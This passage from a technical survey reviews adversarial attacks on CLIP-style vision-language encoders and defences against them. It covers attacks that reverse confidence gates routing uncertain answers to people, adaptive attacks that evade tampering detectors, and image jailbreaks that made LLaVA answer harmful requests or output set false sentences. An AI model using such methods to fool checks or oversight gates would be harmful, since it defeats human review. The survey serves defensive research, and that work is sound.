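| Master image, free gradient search | 10.1% |
| Master image, search near a photograph | 10.3% |
| Master image, evolutionary search | 10.5% |

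A threshold of 11% would accept every painting and reject the other four images. But an attacker who needs only one label can easily get past it. An image that scored 0.55 with one title and 0.15 with the other nine would get 14.2%, more than any real painting.

### Adding labels that should not fit

Adding the caption "Random noise image" to the list of painting titles stopped CLIP from calling static the "Mona Lisa". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into a general method called NegLabel. They take nouns and adjectives from the dictionary database WordNet, measure how similar each is to the real labels in CLIP's text embeddings, and keep the 10,000 least similar. The score is the share that goes to the real labels:

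score = Σ exp(s_i / τ) / [Σ exp(s_i / τ) + Σ exp(n_j / τ)]

Here s_i is the image's cosine score with the i-th real label, and n_j is its score with the j-th negative label. Because the formula sums over all the real labels, a photograph of a husky that CLIP confuses with a malamute still counts as familiar. Some negative labels will match an ordinary photograph by accident, so the method splits the negative labels into groups and averages the groups' scores.

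On the ImageNet test, the AUROC rose to 94.2%, and the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed fell to 25.4%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a larger CLIP model improves these figures only slightly, to 94.8% and 23.8%, and that the paper's own way of choosing the words gives better results.

NegLabel adds up an image's scores for the real labels, which probably makes it weaker against master images, because they match all of those labels. The strongest master image scores about 0.54 with each of the ten titles. At CLIP's usual scale, 10,000 negative words would each have to score about 0.47 to make up half of the total. The image scored only 0.24 with "Random noise image". No study here tests NegLabel on master images.

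### Harder photographs and other encoders

These results depend on how much the unfamiliar pictures differ from the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a newer way of choosing negative labels, but on NINCO, whose pictures are closer to the ImageNet classes, its AUROC is 84.2% and it accepts 60.9% of the unfamiliar pictures.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its 655 unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's validation set, the same source as its 48,365 familiar ones. The best detector reached an AUROC of 72.5% for a small EfficientNet classifier and 81.1% for a transformer pretrained with CLIP.

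Changing the encoder can also reverse a result. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) applied maximum concept matching to CLIP, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed at the 95% threshold.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 53.3% | 29.8% | 38.5% |
| Handwritten digits | Photographs of places | 46.4% | 97.2% | 43.7% |

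SigLIP 2 is the best of the three on the first task, but it accepts almost every photograph of a place as a digit. An operator who changes the encoder or the list of labels therefore has to retest the rejection method.

### Attacking the score directly

All these tests use unaltered photographs. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, altered 128 unfamiliar images to make detectors accept them. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10, two collections of small photographs with different classes. The CLIP score, which resembles NegLabel, was the image's best match among the familiar class names minus its best match among the unfamiliar ones. The other three scores came from a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

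| Score | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered by up to 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, familiar minus unfamiliar names | 94.7% | Below 10% |
| Largest softmax share | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average of the nearest class, after rescaling each direction by its normal variation. The relative version subtracts the embedding's Mahalanobis distance to the average of all classes. An AUROC below 50% means that the altered unfamiliar images tended to score as more familiar than the real familiar ones.

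Fort attacked each score with full access to the model, so the attacks were adaptive. They were simple, with 30 steps along the sign of the gradient, and a stronger attack might have lowered the last figure further. CLIP's text-based score fared worst, though it started at about the same level as the others.

### Training a network to be unsure about noise

An older approach changes the network's training. Having proved that ReLU networks become certain far from their data, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give noise equal shares for all classes. Half of each training batch consisted of labelled photographs, and the other half was smoothed noise. They tried two versions. The first penalises high confidence on the noise itself. The second, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), looks for the most confidently classified image near each noise image and penalises that:

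loss = usual loss on photographs + average over noise z of [max over u near z of log(largest confidence at u)]

"Near" means no pixel value differs by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Normal training | Noise only | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
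| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs after an attack | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered confidence only on plain noise, and a search could still find images near the noise that the model classified with confidence. ACET withstood that search, which used five times as many steps as the search used in training, and it did not reduce accuracy on photographs. But it did not change confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data, and it only partly lowered confidence on attacked ones.

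ACET did not remove the underlying weakness either. Scaling up noise could still make the network 99.9% confident, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. These networks were small. The method also requires control over training, so it offers little to someone who uses a finished encoder.

### Turning confidence against its gate

Many systems that use generative models have a confidence gate, which accepts an answer if the model's confidence is high and otherwise passes the question to a person. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker can reverse such a gate without changing a single character of the answer.

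They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about pictures. GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions, while POPE asks whether an object is present. For each model and set, they used 500 questions that the model had answered correctly and 500 that it had got wrong. They attacked seven measures of confidence:

- the probability of the words in the answer;
- two probes, P(IK) and SAPLMA, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal state whether it is right;
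- two versions of a measure of how stable the answer is when the internal state changes slightly;
- a combination of the individual measures;
- a probe that also takes the answer into account.

The attacker knew the model's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For every picture, the researchers searched once for the change that gave the lowest confidence and once for the change that gave the highest. After each search, they had the model write its answer again and discarded the altered picture if the answer differed at all.

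In the harshest test, the attacker knows which answers are right, and lowers confidence in those while raising it in the wrong ones. A more realistic attacker does not know which answers are right, and instead lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. The researchers could test this attacker fairly on only two of the seven measures, the two with separate reference data. The table gives the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

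| Model | Questions | Unaltered | Attacker knows which are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | GQA | 79.7% | 1.6% | 29.1% |
| | VQAv2 | 72.4% | 1.5% | 39.1% |
| | POPE | 77.9% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | GQA | 78.0% | 0.9% | 35.3% |
| | VQAv2 | 78.7% | 3.9% | 36.7% |
| | POPE | 79.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GQA | 82.8% | 0.7% | 32.7% |
| | VQAv2 | 75.8% | 2.0% | 35.4% |
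| | POPE | 74.5% | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | GQA | 74.5% | 6.0% | 43.2% |
| | VQAv2 | 77.4% | 8.6% | 43.5% |
| | POPE | 73.3% | 0.8% | 36.2% |

The first attacker almost completely reversed the ranking. The second did less damage but still pushed every median below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The second result matters more in practice because attackers rarely know all the right answers.

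Of the 84 combinations of measure, model and question set, 83 fell below 50% under the first attacker. The exception was the answer-aware probe for Molmo on POPE, at 52.0%, which is too close to 50% to count as a success. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_different

Here w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are the same text, such as two answers of "yes". A_same and A_different are the AUROCs for pairs with the same and with different answers. For the exception, w was 0.525, A_same was 56.7% and A_different was 46.7%. The attack could not change the confidence of same-answer pairs enough to mix up the right and wrong answers, and those pairs are about half of the total on POPE.

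An attacker who keeps the answer fixed can still change the probabilities of words the model did not choose, so the researchers limited how far the whole distribution of next words could move. With this limit, 62% of the reversal remained on average for SAPLMA, and the probe's score stayed below 50% in all twelve cases. Confidence can therefore change a great deal with little change in the model's visible behaviour.

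They also simulated a working gate based on the combined measure, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously blocked, even though the attack targeted the word probabilities rather than the gate. For InternVL on POPE, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the gate in 8 of the 12 cases, and in all 12 when the attack targeted the gate itself.

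### Reading confidence from somewhere else

To make the probes more robust, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained them on attacked pictures at several strengths. The more robust probes were less accurate on unaltered pictures. For Gemma on POPE, the most lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 86.5% on unaltered pictures and 6.1% under attack, while the most robust one had 62.9% and 38.5%. No probe met the criteria the researchers had set in advance, which included an AUROC of at least 55% under attack. The researchers left the model unchanged, so retraining the model itself might still work.

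Longer answers helped in some cases. When answers were dozens of words long, P(IK) and SAPLMA stayed between 58% and 62% for InternVL and LLaVA but fell to between 38% and 43% for Gemma and Molmo. Word probabilities failed on all four models. The researchers could not find a property of the models that predicts the difference in the P(IK) and SAPLMA results.

A second model can also check the answer. The researchers gave this second model the picture, question and answer, and varied what the attacker knew about the model. The results are averages over twelve pairs of models.

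| Attacker's access to the checking model | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|
| No attack | 65.5% |
| None | 57.1% |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 60.1% |
| Its numerical scores | 48.0% |
| Its weights | 28.7% |

Keeping the checking model private still helps somewhat, but it was a weak check to begin with. Seeing only its decisions gave the attacker no clear advantage over having no access, while seeing its scores was enough to make the check useless.

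The attack requires the answering model's weights and a separate search for every picture, and the altered pictures do not work on other models. Saving them as medium-quality JPEG files reduced the range over which the attacker could move confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that ask the model several times and compare the answers. The findings are therefore most relevant to systems that run an open model and accept pictures from strangers.

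### Detecting the alteration itself

Other methods check whether the picture has been tampered with, without using the model's answer. To detect master images, Freiberger and colleagues further trained VGG19, an ordinary image classifier, to spot visible traces of the search. They made master images from ImageNet photographs, each for 25 random classes, and mixed them with an equal number of originals. After training on 60,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 99.01% of 10,000 new ones.

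The training and test images came from the same search, run with the same settings against the same small version of CLIP. The result therefore does not show whether the classifier would recognise an evolved master image, one built against another model, or one that an attacker had designed to fool the classifier too. Real collections also do not contain equal numbers of master images and ordinary pictures. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, a site with a million uploads and ten master images would have to review about 10,000 harmless pictures to find the ten.

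A more general approach looks for embeddings that lie off the manifold. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, compare an image's embedding with those of a random batch of ordinary images, using one of four measures. The simplest is the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours. Another is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

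dimension = −1 / average of log(r_j / r_max)

where r_j is the distance to neighbour j and r_max is the distance to the furthest neighbour considered. The other two are Mahalanobis distance and an estimate of how densely ordinary embeddings fill the area.

Their theorem states that an attacked embedding is, on average, further from a random ordinary embedding than an unattacked one. But the proof assumes that attacked embeddings lie more than three times as far from the manifold as ordinary ones can. It also assumes that the attacker pushes the embedding as far as possible from the ordinary distribution, which is not the aim of someone who wants a particular wrong label or wants to avoid detection.

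Against ordinary attacks with a budget of 8/255, the neighbour distance reached an AUROC of at least 99.6% on all five classification sets with a convolutional CLIP. Maximum concept matching ranged from 41% to 96%, so low confidence is an unreliable sign of an attack. The geometric measures performed worse on ALBEF and TCL, two models that merge image and text in a further encoder. When the attack targeted the merged representation, the neighbour distance's AUROC on TCL fell to 33 or 34% in image–text search.

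*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector that computes an image's cosine scores with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It condenses the scores into 43 numbers, which describe how the scores are spread over the categories, whether similar prompts get similar scores, how the pattern differs from that of ordinary images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as altered or unaltered.

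The new detector had an AUROC between 91.0% and nearly 100% across three image sets and three encoders when its training and test images came from the same kind of attack. When trained on only one attack, it still reached 90.1% to 99.8% on four others. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC between 58.3% and nearly 100%, which was higher than the new detector's on some sets.

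The shifted and blurred copies improved detection more than any other addition, but they raised the time per image from about 13 to 30 milliseconds. Their value depends on the attack. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found that the stability of CLIP's embeddings barely distinguished its altered images from ordinary ones. The size of the change also matters, as the detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) performed worst against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two attacks designed to keep the change as small as possible.

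### Attacks that take the detector into account

High detection rates often fall because a detector is just another calculation on the pixels. An attacker who knows it can search for an image that maximises

(success against the model) − ζ · (detector's alarm score)

where ζ sets how much weight avoiding the alarm gets. With 150,528 pixel values to adjust, the two aims rarely conflict much. Suppose the direction that best fools the model has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that raises the alarm fastest. If the attacker removes the part that raises the alarm, 87% of the original effect remains for small changes. An ordinary attack leaves traces simply because nothing in its objective discourages them.

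Freiberger and colleagues report no such attack on their classifier, so its 99% says little about an attacker who knows of it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did try one, and used a different batch of ordinary images for the final test than for the attack. These are the AUROCs for attacks on images in two search collections:

| Encoder and collection | Neighbour distance: ordinary attack | Neighbour distance: adaptive attack | Local dimension: ordinary attack | Local dimension: adaptive attack |
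|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional, Flickr30k | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, convolutional, COCO | 100.0% | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| CLIP, transformer, Flickr30k | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| CLIP, transformer, COCO | 100.0% | 68.4% | 100.0% | 83.8% |

They describe the method as robust, but the results support this only for the local dimension, and not in every case. On Flickr30k with the transformer, the more widely used type of CLIP encoder, the local dimension ranked attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones. The neighbour distance lost most of its usefulness in every case. These results would be expected if ordinary attacks tend to produce off-manifold embeddings but don't need them to fool the model. An attacker can even aim for the embedding of a real photograph of something else, as the attacks on commercial chatbots do.

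Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attacks that knew about their detector, using a transformer version of CLIP:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: adaptive | STL-10: ordinary | STL-10: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Small spatial distortions | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

In the same comparison, the four geometric measures scored between 61.7% and 78.4%, each against attacks designed for it. The response profile scored higher, at 82.4%, perhaps because an attacker has to keep many different numbers normal at once. At that score, a random attacked image still looks less suspicious than a random ordinary one in about 18% of pairs. A site that can tolerate few false alarms would miss many attacks, and a longer or better search by the attacker could lower the score further.

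## Trials of encoders trained to resist attack

Developers can train the encoder so that small changes to an image no longer move its embedding far. In most trials on CLIP, this training raised average accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 15 and 45%. The training usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and much of the protection disappeared when attackers made larger changes than those used in training.

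### Finding the worst perturbation and training on it

Adversarial training repeats two steps:

1. **Attack.** With the model's weights fixed, projected gradient descent looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most.
2. **Training.** With the perturbed image fixed, the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it.

As a single problem, this is

min over weights of the average over images x of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)]

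where δ is the perturbation and ε the budget. The search has to start again after every update, because the new weights have new weaknesses. Training CLIP from scratch in this way is very expensive, so most researchers fine-tune the image encoder of the finished model and leave the text encoder unchanged.

The main methods differ in their loss. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which keeps an attacked image close to the text of its correct label:

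loss = −log( exp(s_y) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)] )

Here s_k is the attacked image's score with label k, and y is the correct label. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of over 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other test sets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of this loss. The loss uses only the label texts of the training set, so it can distort the embeddings of images from other classes. It also ignores the length of an embedding. Doubling the length leaves the cosine scores unchanged but doubles the values passed to a generative model that takes the embedding as input.

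Their method, FARE, compares the attacked image with the original model's embedding of the unaltered image:

loss = max over z near x of |f(z) − f₀(x)|²

where f is the new encoder and f₀ the original one. FARE needs no labels or texts. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give every training photograph exactly its old embedding, and would give the same embedding to every perturbed version within the budget.

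Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that if fine-tuning moves an embedding by a distance d, its cosine score with any text changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's length. In an invented example, moving an embedding of length 10 by 0.1 changes a score by at most 0.02. CLIP multiplies scores by 100, so even this change could alter a label's probability by a factor of about 7 relative to a rival label whose score stays the same. The theorem therefore does not rule out a noticeable loss of accuracy.

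### What robustness costs

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet, using a large version of CLIP and budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Training took two passes through the data, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. They then attacked the encoders with the first two methods in AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The last three columns show averages over 13 test sets that the encoders had not trained on.

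| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other sets, unaltered | Other sets, 2/255 | Other sets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

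TeCoA did best on ImageNet, which it was trained on using the correct labels. On the other datasets, FARE was about 7 percentage points more accurate than TeCoA on unaltered images. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to between 18% and 26% with both methods.

With the larger training budget, the two methods are about equally robust at 4/255. FARE's 0.5-point lead comes from a single two-class set of tissue images, where its accuracy was 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would get by giving nearly every image the same answer. Without this set, both methods average about 31%.

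### Replacing the encoder inside a chatbot

LLaVA, an open generative model, feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into a language model. Because FARE roughly preserves the original embeddings, Schlarmann and colleagues could replace the encoder without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The caption scores below measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Questions answered correctly, unaltered | Questions answered correctly, 4/255 |
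|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The robust encoders were far better than ordinary CLIP at preventing an attacker from choosing the answer. The researchers tried to make LLaVA produce six exact sentences, including false claims about vaccines and a link to a website, using 25 images for each. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps because attacks of 500 steps had been much less successful. All 150 attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP at each attack strength, 2/255 and 4/255. None succeeded against encoders trained at 4/255. Against encoders trained at 2/255, the 4/255 attack succeeded five times with TeCoA and three times with FARE.

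Attacks meant only to spoil the answer still cut caption scores with FARE by more than half. Robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an unaltered picture contained an object. Its F1 score on this task fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

Transfer attacks failed against the robust encoder in these tests. Images built against OpenFlamingo, another model that uses CLIP, cut the caption score of ordinary LLaVA to 25.5, but LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored 115.9 on the same images. The attacker built these images against ordinary CLIP, so the result does not cover an attacker who builds images against a public robust encoder.

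### Preserving what the original model learned

Fine-tuning on a small set of labelled images can make an encoder forget some of what it learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prevent this with PMG-AFT, a method that adds two terms to the TeCoA loss. The first penalises differences between the new model's softmax probabilities for an attacked image and the original model's probabilities for the same attacked image. The second penalises differences between the new model's probabilities for the attacked image and for the unaltered one.

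The researchers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, and averaged the results over 16 test sets. The attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 1/255.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA only | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the original model's shares | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both extra terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

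The term that compares the model with the original mainly restores accuracy on ordinary images, while the other term adds most of the robustness. Both gains are improvements on TeCoA, but the robust accuracy figures are too high because the ten-step attack used to measure them was evidently weak. Undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under that attack, compared with 1.74% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, TeCoA fell to 10.33% and PMG-AFT to 17.91%.

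A broader training set is another way to preserve general knowledge. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, using the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training. Web captions are noisy and can pull embeddings in unhelpful directions, so the method also penalises changes to the scores and embeddings. The penalty on score changes helped robustness, and the penalty on embedding changes helped clean accuracy.

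Some researchers have gone further and trained on attacked images from the beginning. Fu describes Double Visual Defense, a 2025 project that trained a contrastive model this way on a large amount of data, then used attacked images again when teaching a generative model to follow instructions. Fu reports substantial gains in robustness but does not include the project in the survey's numerical comparison.

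### Learning prompts instead of weights

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves both encoders unchanged. It replaces part of a text template, such as "a photo of a", with a few vectors trained so that the model classifies attacked images correctly. Some versions also add learned vectors to the image encoder's input. Training these vectors takes much less computation than changing millions of weights, but most methods use the same vectors for every image.

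Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, adapt the prompts to each image:

1. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a …" for every class. These embeddings are the fixed starting point, which the paper calls the semantic anchor.
2. A small network turns them into extra vectors for the image encoder, which then embeds the image.
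3. A second small network uses this image embedding to adjust four vectors in the text prompt, and the text encoder embeds the classes again.
4. The new text embeddings produce new vectors for the image encoder, which embeds the image once more. The system compares the result with the new text embeddings.

The system does this for 32 randomly modified copies of the image, called views, and averages the scores. Views whose embeddings are similar to those of other views get more weight.

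Liu and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested with ten steps of projected gradient descent at the same budget. These are their ImageNet results, including FAP, an earlier method that uses the same learned prompts for every image:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.12% | 21.43% |
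| FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% |
| FAP | 55.15% | 22.33% |
| Closed-loop prompting | 65.96% | 58.42% |

The older methods gain 13 to 21 points of robustness but lose 5 to 25 points of clean accuracy. Closed-loop prompting appears to avoid this trade-off, since it improves on CLIP on both measures. Part of its higher clean accuracy probably comes from training on ImageNet labels. Over all ten test sets, its clean accuracy was 59.99%, almost the same as CLIP's 59.60%, and its robust accuracy was 52.77%.

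This table may understate how well the fine-tuned encoders can perform. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, also trained TeCoA on ImageNet and got 52.38% clean and 28.55% robust accuracy there, using 100 attack steps. When they trained it on Tiny-ImageNet instead, they got 31.85% and 15.97%, which is much closer to the figures of Liu and colleagues. A better-trained TeCoA would still be far behind 58.42%, but it would appear to lose less clean accuracy.

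### Testing the new defence with an adaptive attack

A defence that uses random views can look stronger than it is, because the attacker calculates the pixel changes using one set of views and the system classifies the image using another. An adaptive attack averages the calculation over several random sets, so that the changes work on most of them.

Liu and colleagues ran such an attack only on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and DTD, a set of textures, so the ImageNet result has no such test. The table compares their main results at 1/255 with those under 100-step attacks that used one or four random draws per step.

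| Test set and training | Main result | One draw | Four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101, trained on ImageNet | 86.94% | 79.55% | 73.14% |
| DTD, trained on ImageNet | 38.95% | 34.28% | 28.72% |
| Caltech101, 16 training images per class | 92.01% | 68.64% | 60.37% |
| DTD, 16 training images per class | 57.57% | 22.93% | 19.28% |

The models trained on ImageNet kept most of their robustness. They still scored higher than all the older training methods in the paper's main comparison, the best of which scored 66.94% on Caltech101 and 19.50% on DTD.

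For models trained on 16 images per class, the adaptive attack reverses the paper's ranking and puts closed-loop prompting below older prompt methods. The older methods reached 68.63% on Caltech101 and 32.72% on DTD under a 100-step attack. Their prompts are the same for every image and use no random views, so averaging over draws would not help an attacker. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain is not an artefact of a weak attack, but they compare closed-loop prompting only with another method that uses random views.

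Four draws may also be too few. When the number of attempts from different starting points rose from one to eight, accuracy also fell, from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on photographs of pets.

Much of the defence seems to come from the random views rather than the exchange between image and text. With the anchor and both small networks removed, robust accuracy on Caltech101 was still 84.46%. With the full method, robust accuracy on DTD at 4/255 was 47.34% with 32 views but 10.26% with only one. The method therefore resembles repairing images at test time as much as it resembles robust training.

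The paper's theorem does not settle the matter. It states that if each pass through the loop shrinks differences by a factor q below 1, a perturbation δ moves the final image embedding by at most

L · |δ| / (1 − q)

where L measures how strongly the image encoder responds to changes in the pixels. Liu and colleagues measured a q of about 0.0001, so the bound is practically L · |δ|. The loop therefore does not amplify an attack. But CLIP is vulnerable because its image encoder responds so strongly to small changes, and the theorem sets no limit on L.

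### Attacks that use many descriptions

TeCoA builds its training attacks with a single text template. Using images from six animal classes, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these attacks also lower an image's match with richer descriptions, such as a sentence about the animal's bill or fur. The attacks always lowered the score with the original template, but they lowered the average score with descriptions from a language model in only 64.8% of cases. A measure that also compares parts of the image with the descriptions fell in only 28.6% of cases. Some images matched the richer descriptions better after the attack than before.

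An encoder trained on such attacks alone might learn to resist only a narrow set of perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, therefore uses a language model to describe each class and keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's text embeddings. The attack alters the image to lower its average score with all five, and the encoder trains on the altered image. SAFT adds this step to TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that keeps the model's attention on the same parts of the image during an attack.

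After training on Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.35% robust accuracy over 15 other test sets, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrank from 3.85 to 1.17 percentage points. After training on the full ImageNet, SAFT's benefit was mainly a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Its best version was slightly less robust than PMG-AFT (31.67% against 32.78%) but had much higher clean accuracy (63.69% against 54.99%).

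The number of descriptions had a surprisingly large effect. Average robust accuracy on four test sets was 50.26% with one description, 45.35% with four, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six. SAFT extends TGA-ZSR, which averages about 47.1% on the same sets, but did worse than it at five of the ten settings. If variety were the main cause of the improvement, accuracy should change more smoothly as the number of descriptions rises.

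An encoder trained with one template can stay robust under simple changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR with 13 templates, 12 of them new to it, including "a tattoo of the …" and "a plastic …". Its average robust accuracy on three test sets stayed between 43.6% and 46.8%. But these templates are much simpler than the descriptions in SAFT's attack, and the comparisons with older defences use standard attacks. Neither shows how well an encoder trained on one template would withstand an attack that lowers an image's match with many detailed descriptions.

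### Beyond the training budget

Exceeding the training budget quickly weakens these defences. Zhang and colleagues trained four methods at 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked them at 4/255:

| Method | Average robust accuracy at 1/255 | Average robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 26.00% | 2.31% |
| PMG-AFT | 27.54% | 6.47% |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.50% | 7.13% |
| SAFT | 35.35% | 8.65% |

The large encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255 lost less, keeping 20 to 27% at 4/255. But attacks on commercial chatbots commonly use 16/255, and none of the classification tests here uses perturbations that large.

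Schlarmann and colleagues did test larger image changes in jailbreak attacks. They gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests with an altered image and counted how many it answered.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

FARE helped even against perturbations much larger than those used in its training, though it protected clearly less well at 64/255. The researchers warn that the test may overestimate robustness, because stronger jailbreaks may exist. Resisting a jailbreak is also easier than classifying an attacked image correctly, since the attacker has to steer the language model towards particular words.

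An encoder trained at 4/255 should also make hubs harder to build, but its training does not cover the budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 used for the ImageBind hubs.

Master images built from random pixels are even further from the images these encoders train on. Turning a mid-grey pixel black takes about 128 brightness steps, which is 32 times a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training controls the encoder's behaviour only near the training photographs, so an attacker who can change every pixel freely can search for images far from them.

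FARE should also leave the modality gap, a likely cause of master images, in place because it is trained to preserve the original embeddings of photographs. An unnatural image could therefore still outscore real photographs, although the robust encoder might make such an image harder to find. The trials of FARE, PMG-AFT, closed-loop prompting and SAFT did not measure how much harder, because they tested resistance to altered photographs. Repeating the free gradient search of Freiberger and colleagues against a FARE encoder would measure this directly, provided the same encoder also scored the real photographs.

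## Trials of repairing inputs at test time, and of formal guarantees

Some researchers try to undo the attack on each image as it arrives, which avoids retraining CLIP. Several of these repairs seem to restore most of CLIP's accuracy, but their developers mainly tested them against attackers who did not know about the repair. Formal guarantees hold against any attacker, but only for very small changes to an image.

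### Regenerating the image

A generative model trained on photographs can redraw a suspicious image. Ideally, the new version keeps the visible content but loses the perturbation, because the model has learned to produce natural images. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used this idea against adversarial illusions, the altered photographs that ImageBind matches to an unrelated text:

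1. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness, produces ten versions of the image.
2. ImageBind and the system that uses its embeddings process each version separately.
3. The most common of the ten resulting labels becomes the answer.

In the main test, an image generator drew a picture from each embedding, and a classifier labelled the picture.

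| Defence | Unaltered photograph, correct label | Illusion, correct label | Illusion, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 36% | 32% | 0% |
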